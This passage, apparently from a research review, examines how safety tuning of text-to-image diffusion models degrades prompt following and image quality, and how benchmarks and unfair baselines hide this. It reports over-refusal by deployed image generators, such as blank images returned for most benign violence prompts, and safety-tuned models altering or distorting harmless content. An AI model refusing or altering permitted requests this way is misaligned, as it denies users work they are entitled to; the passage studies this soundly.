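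The same mistake can therefore lower the score by a few points on DPG-Bench, 25 on TIFA and 100 on GenEval, so equal point drops on different benchmarks aren't comparable.

These checks match human judgments better than CLIP score does. On 800 generated images, TIFA had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIP score. GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIP score reached 80% agreement when Ghosh and colleagues chose the best cutoff score for each task, but it was 22 points behind GenEval on counting.

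GenEval's detector is less reliable on overlapping objects and clip art. If safety tuning made a model's pictures look more like illustrations, GenEval could count errors that a person wouldn't see. T2I-CompBench++ uses CLIP score for relationships such as "holding" or "talking to", and for a third of its score on complex prompts, so CLIP's weaknesses also affect the results in those categories.

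### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Yousaf and colleagues compared their own method, SAGE, with eight existing safety methods, using the same number of denoising steps, guidance scale and random seed throughout. For TIFA, they generated one image for each of the benchmark's 4,081 prompts and had a recent vision-language model, which they call Qwen-3-32B, answer the 25,829 questions. They calculated FID and CLIP score from 10,000 images generated from COCO captions.

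The GenEval column below averages four of the six tasks. Yousaf and colleagues left out position and attribute binding because the base model almost always fails them. ASR is the average over five sets of adversarial or sexual prompts, with NudeNet as the classifier.

| Method | Part it changes | TIFA | GenEval, four tasks | CLIP score | FID | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
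| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| SafeCLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.40 | 38.1 |
| SafeRCLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.31 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.69 | 2.5 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4 |
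| SLD | Guidance during generation | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 75.4 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |

DES is the clearest case of FID improving while prompt following gets worse. It lowered FID by a full point but also lowered TIFA by 4.7 points. TIFA averages 6.3 questions per prompt, so the drop amounts to about one extra wrong answer for every three or four images.

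If scores for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.66 points, and chance could account for a gap of about 1.3 points. DES's loss is much larger than that, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but chance could explain the 0.9-point gap between SAGE and the base model.

DES lowered accuracy on food questions from 84.1% to 71.1%, but accuracy on spatial relations fell only from 52.9% to 51.7%. With 911 food questions, that drop is about 118 more wrong answers. Results for categories with few questions are much less reliable. Only 69 questions concern shapes, and DES's 4.4-point loss there amounts to three questions.

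Yousaf and colleagues mix percentage points with relative percentages, which makes some of these losses look larger or smaller than others. Here are four of their figures in both units.

| Comparison | Figure in the paper | Percentage points | Percent of base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES, overall loss | 6.2% | 4.7 | 6.2% |
| DES, food loss | 13.0% | 13.0 | 15.5% |
| SAGE's gain over DES | 5.0% | 3.8 | 5.0% |
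| AlignGuard's loss on Stable Diffusion 2.1 | "relative drop" of 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0% |

AlignGuard loses 3.2 points and DES loses 4.7. Comparing 3.2 with 6.2, which is not in points, would make AlignGuard's damage look about half that of DES. The appendix also gives DES's food loss as 13.4 points instead of 13.0.

The GenEval results show the same pattern, and another group has reproduced the drop for RECE. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports that the average score over the same four tasks fell from 60.9 for the base model to 55.6 with RECE, close to the fall from 60.8 to 56.2 in Yousaf and colleagues' test. Scores on individual tasks vary more between the studies. The base model drew the right number of objects in 31.6% of images in one study and 36.9% in the other, a gap almost as large as the 5.6 points that DES lost on counting.

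The losses were larger on long prompts. Yousaf and colleagues tested 100 prompts from DPG-Bench, averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The base model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. The sample is small, and CLIP's 77-token limit also applies to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which probably cut off the end of many prompts. But that limit applies to every model compared, so it can't by itself explain why DES scored so much lower than the base model.

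DES's results on T2I-CompBench++ are more mixed. Its score fell from 0.37 to 0.31 for colour, from 0.45 to 0.41 for counting and from 0.31 to 0.27 for complex prompts. It rose from 0.42 to 0.44 for texture and hardly changed for spatial relations.

### CLIP score misses where the damage is, but not that it exists

Yousaf and colleagues argue that CLIP score doesn't reflect these losses. They computed CLIP scores for DES's images for the TIFA prompts and averaged them by category. The averages stayed close to 0.30 in every category, including food, where the TIFA score had dropped most.

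This comparison uses the level of DES's CLIP score in each category but the change in its TIFA score, so it could miss a drop in CLIP score. If the base model had a CLIP score of 0.32 for food and 0.30 for other categories, a DES score of 0.30 in every category would hide the drop for food. Calculating the base model's CLIP scores by category as well would show whether any had fallen.

When scores are averaged over whole models, however, CLIP score and TIFA correlate at 0.97 across the ten models in the main table, and each point of CLIP score corresponds to about four points of TIFA. The correlation between FID and TIFA is weaker, at −0.84, and both DES and SAGE have better FID than the base model.

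DES's CLIP score fell by one point, about what we would expect from its 4.7-point drop on TIFA. The CLIP score reflects the decline, but we can't tell from it that the problems are with food and colours.

### The diagnosis: prompts crowd together

To explain the losses, Yousaf and colleagues examined the text encoder's vectors for benign prompts. They found that safety training can pull these vectors closer together and change which prompts are neighbours, a combination they call semantic collapse. If "three golden retrievers" and "two golden retrievers" get nearly the same vector, the denoiser receives little information about how many dogs to draw.

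They measure crowding with the spread of the vectors. Each prompt i has a vector zᵢ of length 1, and z̄ is the average vector:

S = average over prompts of ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

spread ratio = S after safety training / S in the base model

Because the vectors have length 1, S equals one minus the average cosine similarity between prompts. DES has a ratio of 0.80, which means the average distance between prompts has shrunk by a fifth.

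To measure changes in neighbourhood, they list the prompts nearest to each prompt before and after training:

neighbour overlap = prompts on both lists / prompts on either list

With five neighbours, keeping four of them gives an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, and keeping three gives 3/7, or 0.43. DES averages 0.52.

Within DES, categories with lower spread ratios lost more on TIFA (a correlation of −0.86), as did categories with lower neighbour overlap (−0.90). Food had the lowest spread ratio, 0.68. Across methods, AdvUnlearn had a lower spread ratio than DES (0.72) and a lower TIFA score. SafeCLIP and SafeRCLIP fit the same trend.

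The correlations rest on very few data points. With eleven categories, a correlation of −0.86 is compatible with true values from about −0.54 to −0.96, and the two categories with the largest losses, food and materials, strongly influence it. The comparison across methods covers only four methods that retrain the text encoder. Neighbour overlap doesn't explain much of the difference among them, because DES and AdvUnlearn have nearly the same overlap (0.52 and 0.50) but TIFA scores 8.5 points apart.

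MACE shows that a model can get worse at following prompts without semantic collapse. It changes the denoiser but not the text encoder, so every prompt keeps its original vector. Its TIFA score still fell by 13.7 points, more than DES's or AdvUnlearn's. The score for STEREO, which also changes the denoiser, fell by 6.4 points.

### SAGE as a test of the diagnosis

Preventing crowding and seeing whether scores recover is a better test of whether crowding causes the errors, because correlations can't show causation. SAGE does this by adding two terms to the DES training loss. DES already includes a term that keeps each benign prompt close to its original vector, and the new terms preserve the arrangement of the prompts as a group.

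The first is a penalty that applies only if the spread falls below its original value:

L_spread = max(0, S in base model − S in tuned model)

The second preserves local similarities. For each prompt, Yousaf and colleagues find the 15 most similar prompts in the base model, then compare the similarities before and after training:

L_local = 1 − correlation between old and new similarities over these pairs

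Preserving the old arrangement can also bring back unsafe associations. Yousaf and colleagues therefore add the vector for "nudity" to each benign prompt's new vector before calculating the new similarities. In a smaller test, skipping this step raised average ASR from 1.1% to 4.3%, and ASR on Ring-A-Bell attacks from 2.8% to 14.0%, while CLIP score rose by only 0.1.

| Version | TIFA | CLIP score | FID | Average ASR (%) |
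|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| DES + L_spread | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 | 1.1 |
| DES + L_local | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 | 1.7 |
| DES + both (SAGE) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |

Each term alone recovered most of the lost TIFA score. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations, because the safety training stayed the same and only the added terms changed. The result also shows that most of DES's loss was avoidable. SAGE's ASR is only 0.2 points higher than DES's, yet its TIFA score is within sampling noise of the base model's.

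Yousaf and colleagues conclude that the two terms work best together, but L_local alone had the highest TIFA score. Adding L_spread lowered TIFA by 0.6 points and ASR by 0.5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the ablation doesn't show that both terms are necessary.

It also doesn't completely isolate the cause. Both terms keep the text encoder closer to the base model, and any restraint of that kind might help. The ablations don't test this by strengthening the existing one-prompt-at-a-time term until it keeps the encoder equally close. SAGE also changes the arrangement of prompts considerably. Across 400 benign prompts, distances between pairs had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the original distances, compared with 0.34 for DES. Evidently, the model can still follow prompts almost as well as before after considerable rearrangement.

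### AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1

Yousaf and colleagues ran the Stable Diffusion 2.1 version of AlignGuard, the preference-tuned model by Liu and colleagues, on all the TIFA prompts. The model lost 3.2 points, or about one extra wrong answer for every five images, which is more than twice what chance would plausibly produce. This is consistent with the roughly one-point drop in CLIP score that Liu and colleagues measured on the same generator.

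The errors follow a different pattern from those of methods that retrain the text encoder. The table shows each method's change from its own base model, in percentage points.

| Category | Questions | DES, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SAGE, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AlignGuard, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7,854 | −5.7 | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Animals and people | 3,501 | −4.3 | −3.8 | −3.8 |
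| Attributes | 3,399 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −3.6 |
| Activities | 2,851 | −4.7 | −3.8 | −5.4 |
| Spatial relations | 2,265 | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Locations | 1,840 | −4.4 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Colours | 1,743 | −6.2 | −4.6 | −1.4 |
| Counting | 986 | −4.3 | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Food | 911 | −13.0 | −6.5 | −2.3 |
| Materials | 209 | −9.1 | −1.9 | −4.3 |
| Shapes | 69 | −4.4 | +5.8 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 25,829 | −4.7 | −3.4 | −3.2 |

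DES and SAGE both do worst on food and lose several points on colours. AlignGuard loses little on either. Its largest loss is on activities, meaning what people and animals in the picture are doing. This may be because its training pairs often replace a harmful action with a harmless one, which could affect how the model draws actions in general. Nobody has tested this, but one would expect the different pattern if the damage arises in the denoiser and not in the text encoder.

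Yousaf and colleagues note that their approach doesn't apply to methods that leave text embeddings unchanged. AlignGuard leaves the text encoder unchanged, so their diagnosis can't explain AlignGuard's loss, and adding SAGE's two terms to its training would have no effect. Mechanisms that can harm a denoiser during preference tuning, such as mismatched prompts or a weak pull towards the base model, are better candidate explanations.

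SAGE scored 75.7 on this generator, slightly below AlignGuard's 75.9, and its loss grew from 0.9 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 3.4 on 2.1. Yousaf and colleagues emphasise that SAGE was much safer, with an average ASR of 12.2% against 36.5%.

That comparison favours SAGE because the attacks centre on sexual content. SAGE's training used 6,911 prompt pairs, all from the sexual category, whereas AlignGuard's covered seven categories of harm. A fair test would also count violent, hateful and other unsafe images from both models.

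Training on more categories seems to weaken prompt following. When Yousaf and colleagues also trained SAGE on violence and illegal activity, using 8,931 additional pairs, its CLIP score was 24.9, compared with 26.4 for the version trained only on sexual content and 26.5 for the untuned generator. They don't report TIFA for the broader version, but the relationship between CLIP and TIFA scores in the main table suggests a loss of around six TIFA points. If so, SAGE's near-perfect result on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is partly due to its having only sexual content to remove.

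AlignGuard's 3.2 points are also a raw change, because the study had no matched control.

### Few other structured tests exist

*SafeDiffusion-R1*, which tunes the denoiser with rewards, comes closest to a second test. Its main version was trained on prompts in GenEval's style, and most of its GenEval gain was in drawing two objects together. The score on that task rose from 39.65% to 61.36%, while the counting score fell slightly.

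A version trained only on nudity prompts is more informative because it had no such training. It scored 44.12%, against 42.08% for the base model. With 2,212 images per model, a two-point gain could be chance, but a large loss of prompt following would have shown up. Safety training of the denoiser therefore doesn't have to damage compositional alignment, at least when the target is nudity and the model is trained on images it generates during training.

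Although prompt following improved, FID got worse. On 3,000 COCO captions, it rose from 37.35 to 52.28 for the main version, while CLIP score barely changed. *SafeDiffusion-R1* attributes the rise mainly to training on synthetic images. DES showed the reverse pattern, with better FID but worse prompt following.

The design of the reward mattered far more than the presence of a safety signal. The GenEval score fell to 10.8% when the reward used a different set of safe descriptions with the same training prompts. Another version, trained on the AlignGuard prompts, scored 48.8% and produced nudity on only 0.5% of the test prompts.

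Other comparisons that include AlignGuard or similar methods still rely on the older scores. *When Safety Collides* (2026) retested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but used only FID and CLIP score on 1,000 COCO captions. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a benchmark with a separate score for prompt adherence, but that score is CLIP score divided by the average for Stable Diffusion 3. *Decoupled Safety Control* (October 2026) used FID and CLIP score as its main measures of quality and prompt alignment.

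Tests on newer generators will need harder prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 places two objects correctly in only 3% of GenEval images, so safety tuning can barely lower its score on that task. *RAISE* (2026), one of the best current systems, repeatedly checks and refines images as it generates them. It scores 0.94 out of 1 on GenEval and gets every two-object prompt right. Moderate damage from safety tuning might not make such a capable system fail simple prompts, but DPG-Bench's long descriptions are more likely to reveal it.

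## Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

Safety tuning could spoil images of classical nudes, swimwear, surgery, war history or kitchen knives while barely affecting everyday images. Concept-erasure methods, which edit or retrain a model so that it can no longer draw a named subject, often damage closely related subjects too. Much less is known about whether preference tuning does the same. Park and colleagues ran one small test, with fairly good results, but none of the larger benchmarks compares a generator before and after safety preference tuning.

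A near-boundary benign prompt, such as "a surgeon stitching a wound", is harmless but shares words, shapes or subject matter with the requests that safety training teaches a model to avoid. COCO's everyday scenes include surfers and kitchen knives but few surgeries, battlefields or nude paintings, so an average score on COCO gives these subjects little weight.

### How an average hides the loss

Suppose 2% of TIFA's 4,081 prompts were near-boundary. That would be 82 prompts. If safety tuning cut their score from 80 to 40 and left the rest alone, the overall score would fall by

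0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points

A 40-point drop on the 82 prompts would go unnoticed in the overall score, because it would change that score by no more than the 1.3 points that chance alone could produce. If the 82 prompts were scored separately, the margin of error would be about 9 points, and the drop would be clear.

FID would be even less sensitive to the loss. If the base model's average for some image feature matches the photographs' average, and tuning shifts this feature by 10 in the affected 2% of images, the average over all images moves by only 0.2. FID squares the difference in averages, so this adds 0.04 to the distance, compared with 100 if every image had shifted.

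An overall score limits how concentrated a loss can be. AlignGuard lost 3.2 points on TIFA, and no prompt can lose more than 100, so at least 3% of the prompts must have got worse. The loss could be a near-total failure on a few subjects or a slight decline on most of them. TIFA's category scores don't show which, because they group questions by topic, such as food or activities, rather than by closeness to harm.

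### Blank, altered and distorted images

A model prompted for a surgeon stitching a wound could return a black image, draw a surgeon at a desk with no wound, or draw the operation with fused fingers and smeared skin. Counting refusals detects only the first of these failures. Asking questions about the picture's contents would reveal the missing wound, but detecting the fused fingers would require human raters or a model trained to find visual flaws.

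A preference-tuned generator has no separate mechanism for refusing and normally produces an image for every prompt. It would return blank images only if its training rewarded them, as in the version of AlignGuard that Liu and colleagues trained to prefer black frames. The main risks of preference tuning are therefore altered content and distortion, but the best-developed benchmark for harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones measures refusals.

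### How often deployed systems refuse harmless prompts

In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first large benchmark of over-refusal in image generators. For most categories, they had a language model turn harmless but risky-sounding questions into image prompts, such as one for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. The language model then screened out harmful prompts. Human reviewers checked 100 prompts per category and found that over 92% of those the model had passed were benign. Finally, Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

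The benchmark has 4,600 benign prompts in nine categories. Five systems were tested on up to 1,800 of these and on harmful versions of the same prompts. A response counted as a refusal if the system returned no image or a fully masked one.

| System | Benign prompts refused, all categories (%) | Benign, sexual content (%) | Benign, violence (%) | Harmful prompts refused, all categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
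| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 68.0 | 32.5 | 48.6 |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 57.2 |
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7 | 36.5 | 34.0 | 76.3 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9 | 62.0 | 86.5 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 2.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

FLUX1.1-Pro returned blank images for 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence. Cheng and colleagues selected near-boundary prompts that were likely to trigger a refusal, so their figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter one.

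Cheng and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off, because safer responses to harmful prompts were correlated with more refusals of benign ones (rank correlation 0.898). The trade-off is not strict, however, since DALL-E 3's developer interface refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than FLUX1.1-Pro but only about half as many of the benign ones. In the category of illegal activities, FLUX1.1-Pro refused a larger share of benign prompts (72.5%) than of harmful ones (58.4%), so some of its refusals did not improve safety.

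When a language model reworded the prompts, refusals for sexual content fell from 68% to 50.5% with Imagen 3 and from 36.5% to 7% on the DALL-E 3 website. But only 66% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning (44% for illegal activities), so a lower refusal rate can come from drawing something the user didn't ask for.

Cheng and colleagues left out fine-tuned safety methods on the grounds that these usually address isolated problems, so their results describe filters on prompts and finished images. A preference-tuned model that put clothes on every nude but never refused a prompt would score perfectly on their refusal test. A newer benchmark in *InGuard* (2026) derives its prompts from real images, grades pornography and gore by severity, and includes harmless prompts written to resemble each kind of unsafe prompt. Researchers could give the benchmark's prompts to a preference-tuned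 model and check what it draws.

### What concept erasure does to neighbouring subjects

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring altered content in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. They used seven methods to suppress nudity, violence and disturbing content in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For the 100 dictionary words closest to the suppressed concept by CLIP similarity, they generated ten images per word and checked how often the named subject appeared. The table shows five of the methods, with FID and ImageReward measured on 30,000 COCO captions.

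| Method | Unsafe prompts that still gave unsafe images (%) | FID | ImageReward | Nearby words drawn correctly (%) | "Baby" drawn correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.7 | 13.20 | 0.17 | 60.9 | 100 |
| SLD | 33.9 | 17.84 | 0.11 | 54.1 | 100 |
| ESD | 34.3 | 15.73 | −0.28 | 12.4 | 0 |
| MACE | 34.4 | 22.15 | −1.40 | 13.3 | 10 |
| Receler | 27.2 | 15.88 | −0.07 | 32.7 | 30 |
| UCE | 60.3 | 13.95 | 0.19 | 57.1 | 100 |

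SLD, ESD and MACE left almost the same share of unsafe images, but SLD still drew most of the nearby harmless subjects that the base model could draw, while ESD and MACE lost about four fifths of them. FID was better for ESD than for SLD, so it didn't reflect this loss. ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, fell sharply for ESD and MACE, so some average scores can reveal this kind of damage. UCE preserved nearby subjects well but barely reduced unsafe content.

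The "nearby" words include "machine" and "photograph", which few people would associate with nudity or violence. ESD never drew a machine when asked for one, while the base model did so in eight images out of ten. Some of the loss may therefore be general damage that shows up on very short prompts.

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested subjects that a person would recognise as related to the erased one, such as tigers after erasing cats. The base model drew visually similar subjects correctly in 85% of images, compared with 64% to 83% for the five erasure methods. UCE did best on this measure, but its image quality still suffered. After it erased cats, a score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on related subjects. Participants in an 11-person study also preferred the base model's images to UCE's for overall quality and lack of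 distortion.

They also tried to protect related subjects by adding them to the list of things the model should keep. Adding houses, elephants and boats didn't prevent the flaws. Adding subjects that looked like cats helped, but the more of them the list contained, the more the erased cats reappeared. If preference tuning behaves the same way, training on everyday captions would do little to protect surgical images, and training on surgical images might bring back some gore.

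A third benchmark, from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), tested six erasure methods on 79 everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on subjects that the model should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and it fell most for the subjects closest to the erased one. The benchmark left out people, so its results don't cover the effect on images of human bodies.

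### Ketchup, jam and a preference-tuned model

Park and colleagues tested DUO on harmless subjects that look like the ones it removes. After removing nudity, they prompted the model for "man" and "woman". After removing violence, they prompted it for ketchup, strawberry jam and tomato sauce, which resemble blood.

Park and colleagues report scores for the red foods that include 0.18 and 0.28 for DUO's two settings, 0.11 for SPM, and 0.38 to 0.58 for ESD and UCE. They conclude that DUO preserves these subjects better than existing methods do, so lower scores seem to mean that an image stayed closer to the base model's, as with LPIPS. Read that way, the scores support their conclusion for ESD and UCE but not for SPM. If the score does measure distance from the base model, it can't show whether the ketchup still looks like ketchup.

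Preference tuning has one advantage over erasure on these prompts, because the safe image in each pair gives the model some training on harmless content that is close to unsafe content. But AlignGuard rewrites unsafe prompts so positively that its safe images don't train the model to draw a sombre, legitimate picture of a riot for a history lesson.

Choosing harmless test prompts requires judgement. Cheng and colleagues exclude "baby asleep in a puddle of red paint" from their benign prompts because someone could use it to get a violent image. Ketchup on a plate is an easier case, although it can also look like blood.

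### The "Sleeping Venus"

*The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between safety and image quality that it calls the "Sleeping Venus Dilemma", after Giorgione's painting of a nude goddess from around 1510. A safety-tuned model asked for such a painting might censor the figure and produce a poor image that doesn't match the prompt, because its training rewards safety without regard to artistic value.

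Suppose the tuned model instead paints a beautiful landscape with a sleeping woman in a robe. The robe is the intended result if the developer wanted to prevent nudity, because the prompt then isn't benign. If the developer wanted to prevent only pornography, the prompt is benign and the model has failed to follow it, however well it painted the robe.

Some safety researchers treat artistic nudity as unsafe, at least in their tests. *SACE* (2026) demonstrates the removal of unsafe content with a request for a Renaissance-inspired oil painting of a reclining nude. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), an automatic judge classifies an image of a nude statue as a violation of its nudity policy. There are practical reasons for such a broad rule. A model that can paint a convincing nude in oils has learned much of what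 it needs to make a photographic one, and users can disguise a request for pornography as a request for art. A company making a drawing tool for children would probably want to exclude nudity even from art.

Cheng and colleagues define sexual content as material meant to arouse or to promote sexual services, and they exclude sex education. By that definition, an art teacher's request for the *Sleeping Venus* is harmless, and a model that can't fulfil it has lost some of its ability to depict historical art. Lei and colleagues argue that no single standard suits everyone. A medical educator needs accurate anatomy that a generic filter might flag as explicit, while a parent may want much stricter protection. Adding a robe to the Venus could therefore be an error for one user and correct for another.

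Researchers can reasonably classify nudity in art as safe or unsafe, but they should use the same classification to measure safety and quality. Ruan and colleagues treat the censored Venus as a failure, yet one of their safety measures counts the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects. A faithful copy of the painting would add several detections and make the model look less safe.

The count also includes feet, bellies and armpits, as does the one in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026). On sexual prompts from I2P, these three made up 275 of the 485 body parts detected in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. AlignGuard reduced them to 107, while breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 210 to 30. On another set of sexual prompts, AlignGuard showed fewer breasts, genitals and buttocks than the method Ruan and colleagues propose (37 against 68), but its total was worse because it showed more feet, bellies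 and armpits. A model can therefore improve its score by covering skin that is normally visible at the beach, and it could also start covering that skin when a harmless prompt asks for swimwear.

Detector errors can also lead developers to suppress harmless images if they keep training until the detector flags nothing. In one attack test in *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, but a second check with a vision-language model found no recognisable explicit anatomy in any of them.

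Evaluators could avoid much of the dispute by reporting separately whether the figure is still nude and whether the rest of the picture matches the prompt. People who disagree about the robe can still agree that a missing landscape or a hand with seven fingers is a fault.

### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

In June 2024 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator with two billion parameters. Users soon posted images of badly distorted people, many from harmless prompts such as a woman lying on grass. Many users blamed the company's safety measures, particularly the removal of nude images from the training data. They argued that a model needs to see unclothed bodies to learn how limbs and torsos fit together.

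Stability AI acknowledged in July 2024 that the release had not met its users' expectations, and said much the same in October when it launched Stable Diffusion 3.5. It did not name safety measures as the cause in either statement.

The users' explanation is plausible, but at least two training decisions could have contributed. The Stable Diffusion 3 paper describes using automatic detectors to filter sexual images out of the training data. It also describes tuning models with DPO on ordinary human preferences, which can damage images if the settings are poor. The model's size, its training captions or too little training could also have caused bad anatomy without any safety measure.

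The distorted bodies should already appear in the model before preference tuning if filtering caused them, but not if tuning did. Distinguishing the effects of filtering from faults in the architecture or training would require a second model, trained the same way on unfiltered data. Users had only the finished weights, so they could make neither comparison.

The filtering was evidently incomplete, because Park and colleagues could still use Stable Diffusion 3 to demonstrate the removal of nudity. Their demonstration doesn't show whether the filtering harmed anatomy, since a model can produce some nudity even if its training data included too few bodies in unusual poses. The distorted pictures also don't show the effects of safety preference tuning, because the company's statements don't establish that the released model had undergone any.

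## Weak comparisons and missing controls

The claim that safety tuning does not reduce image quality or prompt-following depends on fair comparisons, and several of the published ones are unfair. Liu and colleagues gave AlignGuard far more information about what to remove than they gave the methods they compared it with. When a competing group re-tested AlignGuard, the other methods did better, and AlignGuard did worse on benign prompts. That group's own method, T2I-SPO, beats the base model on some quality scores, but its training rewards quality as well as safety, so without a matched control nobody can tell how much the safety training reduced quality.

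### AlignGuard's rivals received seven words

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with three methods that work from text alone. SLD steers generation away from unwanted words, ESD fine-tunes the denoiser to suppress a named concept, and UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights that respond to it. Liu and colleagues first gave each method all 723 harmful concepts in their dataset and put those results in a supplement. For the main comparison, they used only the names of the seven harm categories, such as "hate" and "illegal activities". The FID and CLIP scores below come from 3,000 COCO captions.

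| Method | What it received | IP on I2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | – | 0.36 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| SLD | 7 category names | 0.19 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| SLD | 723 concepts | 0.20 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD | 7 category names | 0.25 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| ESD | 723 concepts | 0.18 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 7 category names | 0.30 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| UCE | 723 concepts | 0.25 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
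| AlignGuard | Prompts and image pairs for 723 concepts | 0.11 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

With the full list, UCE produced images almost unrelated to their captions, and ESD was not much better. The defence of the shorter list is that these methods don't scale, so readers would have learned little from a comparison with two broken models, and that AlignGuard's main selling point is its ability to handle hundreds of concepts. ESD and UCE also can't use image pairs, so nobody could have given them everything that AlignGuard received. Liu and colleagues published both sets of results and say they equalised computing time.

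That defence is reasonable for ESD and UCE, but not for SLD. The main text says that all the rivals collapsed, while the table in the supplement shows SLD's CLIP score rising slightly with the full list, to a little above AlignGuard's. Liu and colleagues attribute SLD's stability to the fact that it needs no training, but the cause may be truncation. Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, so if they supplied the concepts as one long string, most of them never reached the model.

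The defence also doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues report no results between 7 and 723 erased concepts. They write that existing methods lose quality with more than 100, which suggests that shorter lists are workable. "Hate" is a vague concept to erase from an image generator. Thirty concrete words, such as "corpse" and "swastika", might have made ESD and UCE safer with less damage. Liu and colleagues also didn't give the rival methods the treatment that helped AlignGuard most, which was to train a separate adapter for each category and merge the results.

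AlignGuard also omits a simpler baseline, a generator fine-tuned on the safe image for each unsafe prompt but not on the rejected one. This baseline would use the same prompts and safe images as AlignGuard, so comparing the two would separate the benefit of preference training from the benefit of better data.

The data advantage probably explains part of AlignGuard's lead in safety. AlignGuard's IP is 0.15 below the best rival's on test prompts from its own dataset, but only 0.08 below on the human-written prompts of I2P and 0.05 below on those of Unsafe Diffusion. AlignGuard also had a low IP of 0.06 on 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts absent from its training, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the rivals on those prompts.

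On benign prompts, AlignGuard barely outperforms SLD. With seven names, SLD's CLIP score is 0.08 points lower and its FID 0.49 points higher, and both gaps are within sampling noise. AlignGuard clearly beats ESD and UCE, but how much that means depends on whether those two were performing near their best.

### The same rivals did better in another group's test

Ruan and colleagues tested AlignGuard, under its earlier name SafetyDPO, and the same three competing methods on the same generator. Their base model's IP on I2P, 0.35, is almost the same as the 0.36 that Liu and colleagues measured, so the safety figures are roughly comparable. The CLIP scores are on different scales, with the base model at 26.6 in one study and 33.52 in the other, so the table gives changes from each study's base model, measured on 3,000 COCO prompts in both studies.

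| Method | IP on I2P, makers' test | CLIP change, makers' test | IP on I2P, re-test | CLIP change, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium strength | 0.19 | −1.28 | 0.20 | −0.8 |
| ESD | 0.25 | −3.91 | 0.21 | −1.2 |
| UCE | 0.30 | −1.51 | 0.24 | −0.2 |
| AlignGuard | 0.11 | −1.20 | 0.13 | −0.9 |

(The re-test's IP for SLD comes from a table that doesn't state the strength.)

In the re-test, ESD and UCE were both safer and less damaged than AlignGuard. When AlignGuard's developers ran their own test, UCE's drop in CLIP score was a quarter larger than AlignGuard's, but in the re-test it was less than a quarter the size. AlignGuard also had the best FID of the four methods in the developers' test and the worst in the re-test, at 22.3 against 18.8 to 20.2 for the others.

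This is fairly strong evidence that Liu and colleagues' settings made ESD and UCE look worse than they need to. It doesn't prove that the seven category names were the cause. Ruan and colleagues say only that they used the version of ESD meant for broad concepts, and they sampled 1,000 I2P prompts rather than all 4,703. AlignGuard remained the safest method by a wide margin, so a developer who wanted broad protection might still choose it. But after the re-test, the claim that it does so with the least damage to ordinary images no longer holds.

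*ShieldCLIP* (2026), which proposes a safer text encoder, also finds a larger FID increase for AlignGuard than for its own method. It reports an FID for AlignGuard of 20.9 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 22.3 on SDXL. It describes a "moderate utility cost" from safety alignment as expected.

### AlignGuard on three sets of benign prompts

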